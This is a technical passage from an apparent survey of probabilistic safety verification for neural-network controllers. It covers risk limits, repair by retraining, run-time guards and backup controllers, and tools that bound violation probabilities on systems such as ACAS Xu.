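p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A limit on the average probability p hardly restricts any single pᵢ. If p is 0.001 across 10,000 drivers, the controller could violate the property on every start for ten of them and never for the rest. A driver might be able to avoid the violating region by taking another road, but a patient whose body clears a drug unusually slowly might be in a dosing network's violating region at every dose.

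Defenders of the probabilistic view can reply that this is an objection to using only an average. Risk regulators set separate limits on individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person comes to harm, and societal risk, the risk of accidents that harm many people at once. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) draws this distinction in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its account of how it decides which risks are tolerable. The HSE assesses individual risk for hypothetical people with stated patterns of exposure, so a regulator could consider a driver who uses the slip road every day without identifying a real one.

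If a limit on individual risk led a regulator to ban network A altogether, ten people a year would be injured instead of five, and the additional victims could fairly ask why the twenty drivers' claims came before theirs. In this example, it would be better for the twenty drivers to keep the existing controller and everyone else to switch, which would reduce the expected number of serious injuries to one every fifty years. But the manufacturer could arrange this only if it knew which drivers encountered the violating states, and it can't learn that from a single figure for the fleet.

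Limits on societal risk address a different weakness of the rule. Ten serious injuries a year in separate accidents have the same expected harm as a thousand injuries on one morning every century. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that society could set its requirements as a societal risk curve, which gives the highest tolerable yearly frequency for accidents of each size. Such a curve could permit the separate accidents and forbid the single disaster. Neural controllers that share the same V can produce many failures at once. A limit on individual risk might not prevent such a disaster, because if a million people used the cars, it would add only 1 in 100,000 to each person's yearly risk.

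## The case for repairing or guarding the violating region first

Some engineers would treat the violating region V as a defect with a known location, and repair or guard it before anyone judges the risk. Similarly, a mechanic who finds a worn brake hose replaces it, even if it would probably last another year. By contrast, rejecting the controller because V exists, or accepting it because V is improbable, means judging the controller as it stands.

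The case for repairing or guarding V first is strongest when the remedy is easy. If a few minutes of computation would remove V, the relevant alternative is the same controller without the fault, and a manufacturer could hardly explain to an injured passenger why nobody ran the computation. The case is weaker if the remedy takes a lot of time or money, or creates new risks. Engineers can change the network, keep the system away from the states in V, or let another controller take over there.

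### Retraining the network

Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, describe a repair loop for ReLU networks:

1. A verifier computes every region of inputs that leads to a forbidden output. The network is linear within each region, so each one has flat sides and corners.
2. The corners become new training examples, because they include the worst violations in the region.
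3. Each example needs a correct answer. Yang and colleagues have no safe network to copy, so they take the network's own output and move it just past the nearest edge of the forbidden set.
4. The network trains on the old and new examples together, and the verifier runs again. The loop ends when no violating region remains and accuracy is above a chosen threshold.

In tests on HorizontalCAS, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks modelled on ACAS Xu, the loop repaired all eleven networks that violated at least one of three properties. Nine repairs took less than a minute and the slowest took 18 minutes. Accuracy changed by between −0.31 and +2.25 percentage points.

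All three properties forbid the network from giving "clear of conflict" the lowest score of the five advisories. Yang and colleagues state that HorizontalCAS chooses the advisory with the highest score, so the property for a distant, slow intruder is the counterpart of P2, whose violations turned out to be acceptable in ACAS Xu. The other two properties concern an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead. A sensible property would stop the network from advising "clear of conflict" there, but these two only stop it from ranking that advisory last. Repair removes violations of a property as written, even if the property itself is mistaken.

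Yang and colleagues also repaired three controllers that had learned by trial and error to land a simulated rocket on a barge. They started new training runs at the corners of the violating regions and penalised each forbidden action. They repaired each controller five times, and all 15 repaired controllers passed verification. The average reward rose in 11 cases and fell in the other four, by as much as 16.5%.

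During these repairs, fixing violations of one property occasionally caused violations of the other. One property requires the controller to stop the rocket from tilting further left, and the other requires it to stop the rocket from tilting further right. The two properties apply to nearby sets of states, so a correction in one set could change the controller's behavior in the other. Later rounds removed the new violations because the loop rechecks both properties each round. An engineer who rechecked only the original fault would have missed them.

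Retraining may also shrink V without removing it. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, designed a training method for that outcome. They first trained networks on 500 collision-free paths to steer a rectangular robot through two rooms joined by a corridor. They then divided the robot's possible positions and orientations into box-shaped cells. For each cell, they computed a box containing every state the robot could reach in one step, measured how much of that box lay outside the cells known to be safe, and retrained the network to reduce that amount. They repeated the calculation and retraining 50 times for each of three networks.

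| Hidden layers | Cell width | Fall in unsafe volume | Rise in training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 50 neurons | 0.1 m | 84.6% | 7.2% |
| 3 layers of 50 neurons | 0.25 m | 54.4% | 5.6% |
| 2 layers of 50 neurons | 0.1 m | 30.9% | 7.4% |

The training loss mainly measures how far the network departs from the example paths, so its rise suggests some loss of task performance. Vlantis and colleagues expected this, since their method puts safety first. They use the unsafe volume as a bound on the volume of initial states from which the robot may leave the safe set. The bound covers only one step, and part of the decrease may come from tighter calculations rather than safer steering. The unsafe volume didn't reach zero for any of the networks, so someone would still have to judge the remaining risk.

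### Correcting an action before it is too late

In a closed loop, a controller's mistake can come long before the violation. A car may already be too close and too fast for any braking to help, so changing its last action wouldn't prevent the crash. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) calls the states from which a violation is unavoidable the losing set. The paper's repair program, ReachECO, looks for the last point at which a different action would still have prevented the violation.

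ReachECO handles controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each. It computes forwards from the initial set until some reachable states violate the safety property, then tries other actions at that step. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence of actions that is one step longer. Each successful search produces a list of acceptable actions for certain cells. A solver then chooses one action per cell that fits all the lists, preferring actions close to the original ones, and the forward computation resumes. The program ends by either proving safety or returning "unknown".

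Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on the car-following problem that Teuber and colleagues had used. It repaired all five of their trained controllers, in about 19 seconds each, and proved them safe for unlimited time. The only information it needed was which states count as a collision and that full braking was available. The repairs changed 12.6% of the cells on average. Kresse and colleagues also obtained proofs by fine-tuning the same type of controller on its failures, but this changed 96.9% of the cells.

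A retrained network may act differently anywhere, so test results for the old network no longer apply to it. After a local patch, the earlier results still hold for every trajectory that avoids the changed cells.

In another problem, a simulated car completed 1,000 runs without a violation, but the verifier could not prove it safe. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells contained rare violations or the verifier's approximations had raised a false alarm, but the repair was so quick that nobody needs to find out.

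These results come from systems with few state variables and from an unusual type of network that is equivalent to a digital circuit. Kresse and colleagues also tried patching an ordinary ReLU network. The patch changed the network's behaviour very little, but their verifier could not process the patched network, so they could not prove that the repair had worked.

### Keeping the controller away from the region

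An operator can leave the network unchanged and forbid its use in conditions that lead to V. Engineers enclose V in a slightly larger set that the operator can recognise, remove that set from the permitted initial states, and prove that the remaining states are safe. Bak and Tran's proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second could support such a restriction, though only for their modified version of the ACAS Xu networks.

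Such restrictions suit quantities that someone can choose before the controller takes over, such as speed, altitude or weather. They don't suit the distance to the car ahead, because a driver can't guarantee that it will never be 90.04 metres.

A restriction on starting states also protects only up to the horizon, because a trajectory that starts outside V can enter it later. This is enough if the task ends by then, as a docking manoeuvre might, but not for a task like driving, which can continue past the horizon.

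### Guards and backup controllers

A guard handles entries into V during operation. In the Simplex architecture, a long-established design in control engineering, a complex controller does the normal work and a simple, verified one serves as backup. A monitor checks the state at every step and switches to the backup if the state approaches a region where the complex controller is unsafe. It may switch back later. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes this approach as run-time assurance. The emergency brake that Teuber and colleagues propose for the last unproved corner of their cruise-control problem would be such a backup.

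A guard can also adjust the network's action instead of replacing the network. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, built such a guard for a small wheeled robot and a simulated boat. They recorded the states that led to collisions during training, then searched the neighbourhood of each one for regions where the network acts unsafely. These regions help to set a safe distance d from obstacles. The guard then uses a control barrier function, a measure of how far the system is from danger:

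h = (distance to the obstacle)² − d²

The guard limits how fast h can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as h does. So if the robot's motion follows the model, the robot can approach the safe distance but not cross it. Whenever the network outputs a velocity that would break the limit, an optimiser finds the smallest correction that respects it.

In simulation, the guarded controllers had no collisions in 100 trajectories. On the real robot, the collision rate fell from 24.9% to zero over ten trajectories, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 72.7% to 100%. Ten runs are too few to establish a low collision rate, since a robot with a 10% chance of crashing on each run would complete ten without a crash about 35% of the time. Marzari and colleagues also did not test a guard that simply kept a fixed distance from obstacles, so it is unclear how much the search for unsafe regions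 contributed.

Guards can interfere with the task. Vlantis and colleagues warn that a conflict between a controller and a barrier function can leave a robot stuck. But Marzari and colleagues observed their guard freeing robots that the network had left almost motionless.

### The risk that remains

If a guard catches a share c of the entries into V, the violation probability that remains is

(1 − c) × μ(V)

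Network A, the braking controller, has a violation probability of 0.001. A guard with c = 0.99 reduces it to 0.00001, or from 1,000 violations per million starts to 10.

The guard also adds risks. The handover to the backup may fail, and a false alarm may cause an accident, for example by making the car brake hard in dense traffic. The full sum is

residual risk = (1 − c) × μ(V) + c × μ(V) × k + a × q

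where k is the share of handovers that fail, a is the probability of a false alarm per start, and q is the probability that a false alarm causes a failure as serious as a violation. The table uses invented values of k = 0.01, a = 0.01 and q = 0.001, and counts failures per million starts.

| Without a guard | Missed entries | Failed handovers | False alarms | Total with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
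| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 10 | 29.9 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | about 10 |

The guard removes 97% of the first controller's risk but makes the second ten times as dangerous. Better detection would not help much in either case. Raising c to 0.999 would only lower the first total from 29.9 to about 21, because failed handovers and false alarms would then cause nearly all the failures. A smaller V should trigger fewer false alarms, but sensor errors and safety margins will always cause some.

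It therefore isn't always right to deal with V before judging the risk. In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) first compute a lower bound on the probability that a noisy system stays safe for a given number of steps. If the bound meets the required level, they certify the system unchanged. Otherwise they add the smallest possible corrections, only in the regions that contribute to the danger. Judging the risk first makes more sense when the fix is a guard with risks of its own. It is harder to defend when a verified repair is available and takes little effort, because a repair adds no false alarms or handovers.

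Knowing where V is makes the guard much easier to test. An engineer can start simulated runs inside V and count how often the guard reacts. If c were below 0.99, the guard would pass 300 such tests in a row less than 5% of the time. In ordinary driving, the car would need about 300,000 starts to enter V 300 times.

### Time, sensors and location

A backup must take over while it can still prevent the violation. If a car is closing on another at speed v, and its backup brakes with deceleration B after a delay d, it avoids a collision only if the gap exceeds

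v × d + v² / 2B

A car travelling at 12 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in 9 metres. Network A, which fails at gaps of about 90 metres, leaves more than six seconds for the handover. Network B, which fails at about 10 metres, leaves 0.08 seconds, less than one step of a controller that acts ten times a second. A guard for B would have to react well before the car reached V, so it would raise more false alarms.

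Guards often use the same sensors as the network, which can be a strength or a weakness. Suppose the network acts wrongly whenever its distance reading is between 90.0 and 90.1 metres. A guard with the same reading detects every case, even if the sensor is inaccurate. If the guard has its own sensor, and the two readings can differ by half a metre, it must react to any reading between 89.5 and 90.6 metres. If all distances are equally likely, ten out of eleven alarms would be false. But if a shared sensor reports 50 metres when the true distance is 5, the network may respond correctly to the wrong distance, and the guard will detect nothing. A separate sensor could reveal that error, which no repair of the network would fix.

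Engineers also have to locate V, which is harder than measuring it. Random sampling can estimate μ(V) without finding the region's boundaries. That estimate may be enough to accept or reject a controller, but a guard has to detect whether the current state is inside V. Marzari and colleagues searched only around states that had led to collisions in training, so they could have missed a region that the controller never reached in training. Even a complete list may be unwieldy. Teuber and colleagues found 49,428 violating regions in a single network.

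A guard that checks the proposed action does not need such a list. In the car-following problem, a computer could check whether each action the network proposes is in Teuber and colleagues' control envelope, the set of actions they proved safe, and brake if it is not. This also covers violations nobody has found. Someone must first prove that such an envelope keeps the system safe, and the guard will sometimes override harmless actions. Where no such proof exists, a guard built from a list of regions protects only against the part of V that engineers have located.

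## How the probability of violation is computed

Engineers need a figure for μ(V), the probability that an input lies in the violating region, to decide whether to accept a controller or whether a guard is worth the risks it adds. The simplest method is to draw random inputs, run the network on them and count the violations. This works for networks of any size but gives at best a confidence bound, a limit that holds with a stated probability. Several research groups have built tools that prove limits on μ(V) instead. Most of these tools analyse the network alone, so V here is usually a set of network inputs.

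### Branch and bound with probabilities

A yes-or-no verifier can stop at the first violating input. A tool that measures V has to continue until it has dealt with nearly all of the probability. Boetius and colleagues adapt branch and bound for this purpose:

1. Start with one box that contains every possible input.
2. Compute bounds on the network's output over the box. Boetius and colleagues use CROWN, a method that encloses each layer between linear functions and usually gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic.
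3. If the bounds prove that the property holds for every input in the box, mark the box safe. If they prove that it fails for every input, mark the box unsafe. Otherwise the box is undecided.
4. Add up the probability of the safe boxes and, separately, of the unsafe boxes.
5. Split the undecided boxes, starting with those that carry the most probability, and return to step 2.

The boxes overlap only at their edges, so their probabilities can be added. The safe probability, 1 − μ(V), must then lie in this interval:

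sum over safe boxes ≤ 1 − μ(V) ≤ 1 − sum over unsafe boxes

Network A, the braking controller that fails at gaps between 90.0 and 90.1 metres, shows how the interval shrinks. Suppose all gaps from 0 to 100 metres are equally likely, each round cuts every undecided box in half, and the tool can decide any box that lies entirely inside or entirely outside V. The first cut produces a safe box from 0 to 50 metres and an undecided one from 50 to 100.

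| Rounds | Safe boxes | Unsafe boxes | Undecided boxes | Interval for the safe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.99609 | 0 | 0.00391 | 0.99609 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.99805 | 0 | 0.00195 | 0.99805 to 1 |
| 11 | 0.99854 | 0.00049 | 0.00098 | 0.99854 to 0.99951 |

For the first ten rounds, no box lies entirely inside V, so the upper end stays at 1 and the tool has not shown that the network ever fails. In the eleventh round, the tool finds that the box from about 90.04 to 90.09 metres is entirely unsafe. This puts the violation probability between 0.00049 and 0.00146. Its true value is 0.001.

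Boetius and colleagues prove that the interval is valid after every round, so an engineer can stop the calculation as soon as the interval is enough to decide the question. In the earlier comparison with an abrupt but safe controller, network A was the better choice if its violation probability was below 0.002. After ten rounds, the undecided boxes have a total probability of 0.00195. Even if they were all unsafe, A would be within the limit, so this comparison doesn't require an eleventh round.

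Boetius and colleagues also prove that, with suitable rules for choosing and splitting boxes, the two ends of the interval converge. The proof requires that the output has zero probability of lying exactly on the edge of the property and, like the rest of their analysis, does not account for rounding errors. If the limit exactly equals the violation probability, as a limit of 0.001 would for network A, the interval shrinks around the limit forever without excluding either answer. A slightly higher or lower limit avoids the problem.

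The distribution affects the probability of each box, but not whether the box is safe. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides. For an input that follows a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the side from a to b has probability

½ × [erf((b − m) / (√2 σ)) − erf((a − m) / (√2 σ))]

where erf is the error function, which standard software can evaluate. This formula doesn't work directly for correlated inputs, such as a speed and a distance that tend to rise together. Boetius and colleagues solve this by adding a linear layer at the front of the network. The new layer turns independent Gaussian inputs into correlated ones, and the tool splits the independent inputs into boxes.

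A Gaussian variable also has no largest value, so the starting box has to be infinitely wide. The tool cuts this box at zero and then cuts the outer part at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An infinite box always remains at the end, but its probability soon becomes tiny.

### Why precision is expensive

Undecided boxes collect along the edge of V. Network A has only one input, so the edge is two points, and at most two boxes are undecided after any round. With two inputs the edge is a curve, and halving the sides of the boxes roughly doubles the number that touch it. With d inputs, each halving multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(d−1) but only halves their total probability. For an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, halving the undecided probability takes about 16 times as many boxes, and reducing it a thousandfold would take about a trillion times as many.

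A result in complexity theory suggests that no method will avoid this growth for every network. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting a network's violating inputs, a task they call #DNN-Verification, is #P-complete. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

The hardness proof for #DNN-Verification builds on the Reluplex proof of NP-completeness, which turns a logical formula into a network. In this construction, each way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast method for counting violating inputs would therefore also count the solutions of any such formula, and nobody has found a fast way to do that. #DNN-Verification covers only the case where all inputs are equally likely, so computing μ(V) for general distributions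 is at least as hard.

Marzari and colleagues also give an exact counting method that can use any sound and complete yes-or-no verifier. It runs the verifier twice on each box, once to look for an input that violates the property and once to look for an input that satisfies it. If both exist, it halves the box and repeats both searches on each half. The method took three to four hours on small networks with two inputs, but had not finished after 24 hours on similar networks with five inputs.

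These times depend heavily on the verifier and on how it divides the boxes. Boetius and colleagues process many boxes at once and use a quick estimate to choose which input to split. They tested their tool on a problem from an earlier study of the ACAS Xu networks, which was to find how likely small random changes in the input were to alter the network's output. Their tool took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, the earlier study's tool. SpaceScanner's code is not public, so Boetius and colleagues used its developers' published times, which came from more powerful hardware. A test on equal machines would probably show a larger difference.

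Boetius and colleagues also built a harder set of problems, in which networks predict income from up to eight facts about a person. Their tool solved seven of the eight problems within an hour. Such results show that tools can give useful answers for small networks despite worst-case hardness, but they are weak evidence about controllers that take camera images and so have thousands of inputs.

### Confidence bounds from samples

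An approximate count is also hard to guarantee. An algorithm that always came within a fixed factor of the true count would have to distinguish zero violations from one, which is the NP-complete question that yes-or-no verifiers face. Marzari and colleagues therefore accept a small chance of error. Their method, CountingProVe, repeats the following procedure:

1. Draw some violating inputs from the current box and cut the box at their median along one dimension, so that about half of the violations should fall on each side.
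2. Choose a side at random and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
4. After s cuts, multiply that count by 2ˢ to estimate the total.

Each violating input survives a cut with probability ½, so it survives all s cuts with probability 1/2ˢ. The estimate is therefore right on average, even if the cuts divide the violations unevenly. But the estimate from a single run can be far too high, for example if most of the violations happen to be on the sides the run keeps.

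CountingProVe corrects for this by dividing each estimate by 2^β, for a small number β, and using the lowest of t estimates as a lower limit. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Each reduced estimate therefore exceeds the true count with probability at most 1/2^β, and all t do so with probability at most 1/2^(βt). Marzari and colleagues set β to 0.02 and t to 350, so the lower limit is wrong with probability at most 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%. Bad cuts make the limit less informative but don't increase this probability.

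Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper limit on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues report at least 99% confidence for the resulting interval. But each end has a 0.8% chance of error, so the guaranteed confidence for both ends together is only about 98.4%.

For property P2 and ACAS Xu network 2-7, CountingProVe gave a violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. For network 2-1 the range was 0.45% to 5.01%, so the upper end is eleven times the lower.

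*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, a later paper by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, presents a method for listing the safe regions as well as measuring them. The method, ε-ProVe, divides the input set into boxes as branch and bound does, but it decides whether a box is safe by running the network on 3,500 random inputs from it. It marks the box safe if all of them satisfy the property and unsafe if all of them violate it. If the results are mixed, it splits the box, down to a minimum size.

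If more than 0.5% of a box violated the property, the probability that 3,500 draws would all miss the violations would be less than

0.995³⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000002

Even over 10,000 boxes, ε-ProVe guarantees with 99.9% confidence that no box it marks safe has violations in more than 0.5% of its volume.

On network 2-1 and P2, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds and marked 2,462 boxes safe, which together cover 97.47% of the volume. If the remaining volume and 0.5% of each safe box are unsafe, the violation rate is about 3.0%, a tighter upper limit than CountingProVe's 5.01%. A million random draws from the whole input set gave an estimate of about 0.75%, which is below both limits.

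The 0.5% allowance makes ε-ProVe unsuitable for showing that a very small V is small enough. V takes up 0.1% of network A's input range. In about 3% of runs, the first 3,500 draws would all miss it, and ε-ProVe would mark every gap from 0 to 100 metres safe. If V were one centimetre wide instead of ten, this would happen in about 70% of runs. The guarantee would still hold in both cases, because V takes up less than 0.5% of the box. Lowering the allowance to one in a million with the same confidence would require about 16 million draws per box.

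A sound bound is more useful for a controller that must fail less often than that. But ε-ProVe could still help an engineer retrain a network or place a guard, because it quickly shows where the larger unsafe regions are.

### Tracing the linear pieces of a network

Boxes fit the edge of V poorly because it is rarely parallel to their sides. StarV, the tool by Tran and colleagues, instead uses the flat-sided regions in which a ReLU network is linear.

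StarV represents a set of inputs as a ProbStar, which is a linear transformation of Gaussian variables together with limits on their values. A linear layer turns one ProbStar into another. If a ReLU's input is positive for part of the set and negative for the rest, StarV splits the set in two and processes each part separately. At the last layer, it finds the part of each output set that violates the property, traces it back to the original Gaussian variables and calculates its probability. It then adds these probabilities to get the probability of violation.

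Tran and colleagues call this method exact because it follows every piece without approximating any. But the number of pieces can be large. For network 1-6 and P2, StarV produced 376,352 output sets, of which 80,621 contained violations, and took 21 minutes. For network 1-7 and another property, P3, it produced only 500 sets and took less than eight seconds.

A faster version discards any piece whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. To keep the result sound, StarV adds the discarded probability to the upper limit. With a threshold of 0.00001, network 1-6 took less than four minutes, but the result was a range from 0.0000039 to 0.054, whose upper end is nearly 6,000 times the exact value. The average piece in the exact calculation has a probability of about 0.0000026, so the faster version discarded most of the pieces, which together held about 5% of the probability. When V itself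 consists of thousands of tiny pieces, the faster version discards much of the probability of violation that the engineer wants to measure.

ProbStars also require the network to be piecewise linear, so they work for ReLUs and a few similar activation functions but not for smooth ones such as tanh, which some controllers use.

### Choosing where to cut

Boxes also work with smooth units, and a tool can save computation by cutting the boxes in better places. Ordinary branch and bound halves a box at its midpoint, regardless of where the edge of V lies. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to choose the cuts.

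The method takes the undecided box with the most probability and runs the network on inputs drawn from it. If some inputs are safe and others unsafe, it draws more and tends to keep those whose outputs are close to the boundary between satisfying and violating the property. It then fits a regression tree, a statistical model that repeatedly splits data at a value of one variable so that the results within each part are as similar as possible. Each final branch of the tree corresponds to a new box, which CROWN tries to prove safe or unsafe. The method then repeats these steps on the boxes that remain undecided.

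Like ε-ProVe, this method draws samples inside boxes, but it uses them only to decide where to cut the boxes. It counts a box as safe or unsafe only after proving that it is. An unlucky sample therefore leads to bad cuts and a wider interval, but can't make the interval wrong.

Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar on nine ACAS Xu networks. Both tools stopped refining any region with a probability below 0.00001. For network 1-6, the new method produced a probability interval 0.015 wide in 47 seconds, and ProbStar produced one 0.063 wide in 316 seconds. The new method was faster partly because ProbStar cannot use a graphics processor. Without parallel computation, the new method took about two minutes and ProbStar took about 47 minutes.

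Li and colleagues tried 250 combinations of settings on network 1-6 and used the best one for all nine networks, so the comparison on network 1-6 is biased in favor of the new method. ProbStar's interval was four times as wide as the new method's on that network, but only 1.1 to 2.6 times as wide on the other eight. The new method's intervals were still narrower on those eight, so the improvement doesn't depend on the tuned case alone.

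The comparison with branch and bound is less informative because Li and colleagues used a basic version that always halves the longest side of a box. This version did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. Boetius and colleagues had found that choosing the side more carefully works better in practice.

Li and colleagues describe P2 as a rule against choosing "clear of conflict" as the best advisory, but Reluplex tested a rule against rating it the worst. The probabilities from this study therefore don't show how often the networks violate the version Reluplex tested. The interval widths still show how precisely each method can measure a violation probability.

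An interval 0.015 wide is too imprecise for most safety decisions. Li and colleagues stopped when no undecided box held more than 0.00001 of the probability, but more than 1,500 of these boxes remained for network 1-6. The interval's upper end was also 1 (to six decimal places), so the calculation did not establish whether the network ever violates the property. A yes-or-no verifier might answer that question in seconds because it needs only one bad input, whereas the upper end falls only when the tool finds an entire box of bad inputs.

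Results were much worse for two nine-input networks that land a simulated rocket. Across four combinations of network and property, 8% to 65% of the probability remained undecided, compared with 36% to 83% for ProbStar. With nine inputs, halving the undecided probability takes about 256 times as many equal-sided boxes, so running the calculation longer would not help much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still slows down sharply in the worst case as the number of inputs grows.

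### The unexamined remainder

Undecided boxes are not the only source of doubt. Some tools also begin with a limited set of inputs, and the stated distribution may give some probability to inputs outside it. Both kinds of unexamined probability could belong to V, so a sound upper limit has to include them:

μ(V) ≤ probability found unsafe + undecided probability + probability outside the analysed set

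Tran and colleagues report both the probability mass that StarV found unsafe and this worst case. They also ran three yes-or-no verifiers, NNV, Marabou and nnenum, on the same problems. P3 forbids a network from rating "clear of conflict" as the best advisory when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. P4 forbids the same rating when the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft.

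| Network and property | Yes-or-no verifiers | Violation probability (StarV, exact) | Worst case | Share of 10 million random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6, P2 | Violated | 0.00000907 | 0.0134 | 0.0000004 |
| 1-7, P3 | Violated | 0.987 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-9, P4 | Violated | 0.989 | 1 | 1 |

Yes-or-no verifiers return "violated" for all three problems, but that verdict doesn't show how often violations occur. Network 1-6 violates its property about nine times in a million, while the other two violate theirs on every input that StarV analysed.

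The table is weak evidence about the safety of ACAS Xu, because the Reluplex team did not apply these properties to these three networks. All three networks handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the Reluplex tests of P2 covered only the networks for other previous advisories. A violation rate of 100% may mean only that the property does not suit the network.

For network 1-6, the worst case is about 1,500 times the exact value. StarV analysed a box that holds 98.66% of the input distribution and found violations in it with a total probability of 0.00000907. It did not analyse the other 1.34%, so those inputs are all counted as violations in the worst case. The exact calculation left no undecided pieces, so the whole difference comes from cutting off the tails of the distribution.

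The figure of 98.66% matches a common convention. A Gaussian variable stays within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973, and for five independent inputs

0.9973⁵ ≈ 0.9866

With a cut-off at three standard deviations, the probability outside the box grows with the number of inputs, and for nine inputs it would be 2.4%. With five inputs and a cut-off at five standard deviations, it would be about 0.000003, less than the violation probability that StarV found inside the original box. But the new box would have about 13 times the volume, so StarV would probably have to trace many more pieces.

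How much the remainder matters depends on what lies outside the box. If the controller can meet those inputs in use, and the property is meant to cover them, then the only proven limit for network 1-6 is 0.0134. An engineer who needs a violation probability below one in a thousand would have to reject the network or extend the analysis. If the property doesn't apply outside the box, the engineer can restrict the question to inputs inside it:

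0.00000907 / 0.9866 ≈ 0.0000092

The same choice arises with any distribution that extends beyond the analysed set. An engineer who quotes the smaller figure needs a reason why the excluded inputs don't matter, such as a physical limit on speed or a rule that prevents the controller from operating there.

For network 1-6, random sampling and StarV's exact calculation differ by more than chance can explain. Ten million random samples gave a violation probability of 0.0000004, which corresponds to four violations. StarV's exact value is about 23 times as high, which corresponds to about 91. If 91 were expected, the probability of seeing four or fewer would be less than one in 10³⁰. Even the lower limit from StarV's faster version, 0.0000039, corresponds to about 39 violations.

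Cutting off the tails doesn't explain the gap between the two figures either, because drawing from the whole distribution instead of only the analysed box would change the expected number of violations inside the box by less than 2%. Either one figure is wrong or the two calculations measured different things. Tran and colleagues note that sampling needs a very large number of draws when violations are rare, but they don't explain the gap.

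If an engineer's limit were one violation per million inputs, network 1-6 would pass easily on the sampled figure but exceed the limit ninefold on the "exact" figure. Until someone explains this disagreement, neither figure is a safe basis for accepting the network at that limit.

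## How violations develop over time and whether they cause harm

A tool that analyses only the network gives the probability of a bad output. But there are many steps between a bad output and a crash, during which the controller may correct its mistake or make it worse.

### From one bad output to a whole run

Suppose network A's only fault is that it brakes too weakly when the measured gap is between 90.0 and 90.1 metres. V is then a set of network inputs, and μ(V) is still 0.001 if all gaps are equally likely. The controller acts ten times a second as its car approaches a slower one and the gap shrinks steadily from 100 metres to 50.

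| Closing speed | Distance closed per step | Probability of at least one bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.1 m | 1 |
| 2 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.5 |
| 10 m/s | 1 m | 0.1 |

The slow approach takes 500 steps and is certain to produce a bad output, because the car has to pass through the strip to get from 100 metres to 50. A car that follows at a steady 70 metres never enters the strip, however long it drives. The single-step probability of a bad output is 0.001 in both cases. If each step were an independent draw with that probability, the chance of at least one bad output in 500 steps would be 39%.

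The figure of 0.001 can be just as misleading about harm. Suppose the bad output makes the car's deceleration 5 metres per second squared too low. After a tenth of a second, the car is travelling half a metre per second too fast and is 2.5 centimetres closer than it should be. With 90 metres left, the network's next actions easily correct this. Every slow approach then contains a violation, but none ends in a crash. In the tail chase that Bak and Tran found, by contrast, the network turned a safe aircraft back into the intruder's path, and its later advisories did not prevent the collision.

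Engineers therefore also need the probability, written p_N(x), that a run starting from x reaches an unsafe state within N steps. If the motion is deterministic, p_N(x) is either 0 or 1, and V is the set of starts where it is 1. If the motion is partly random, p_N(x) can also take values in between, so starts can no longer be sorted into those inside V and those outside it. The system's overall probability of failure is the average of p_N(x) over the distribution of starts.

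### The worst case, cell by cell

Sydney Katz and colleagues compute an upper limit on p_N(x) for every start. They divide the state space into boxes called cells. For each cell c, a network verifier finds the set A_c of all actions that the network might take somewhere in the cell. They then apply this rule:

P(c) = max over a in A_c of [ Σᵢ pᵢ × max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′) ]

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th random outcome, such as a particular acceleration of the other aircraft. Cᵢ contains every cell the system could reach from at least one point in c after action a and outcome i. Any cell that overlaps the unsafe set has P(c) = 1. The calculation starts with P(c) = 0 for every other cell and applies the rule repeatedly until the values settle.

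Both maximums are pessimistic. For example, in most of a hypothetical cell the network brakes, but in one corner it holds the car's speed constant. The car ahead brakes hard with probability 0.1.

| Action | If the car ahead brakes hard (0.1) | Otherwise (0.9) | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.02 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Hold speed | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.059 |

The rule gives the whole cell a limit of 0.059, however small the corner is. Splitting the cell separates the corner, so most of the cell then gets a limit of 0.002. A small region of bad actions therefore raises the limit for the area around it until the cells are small enough to isolate that region.

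Katz and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance system for which CORA's results depended strongly on the pilot model. Their version has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. They assigned a probability to each pilot response instead of assuming a middling or worst-case pilot. Every second, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards at an eighth of gravity, accelerate downwards at the same rate, or not accelerate. The pilot responds to an advisory a second late and accelerates in the opposite direction 20% of the time.

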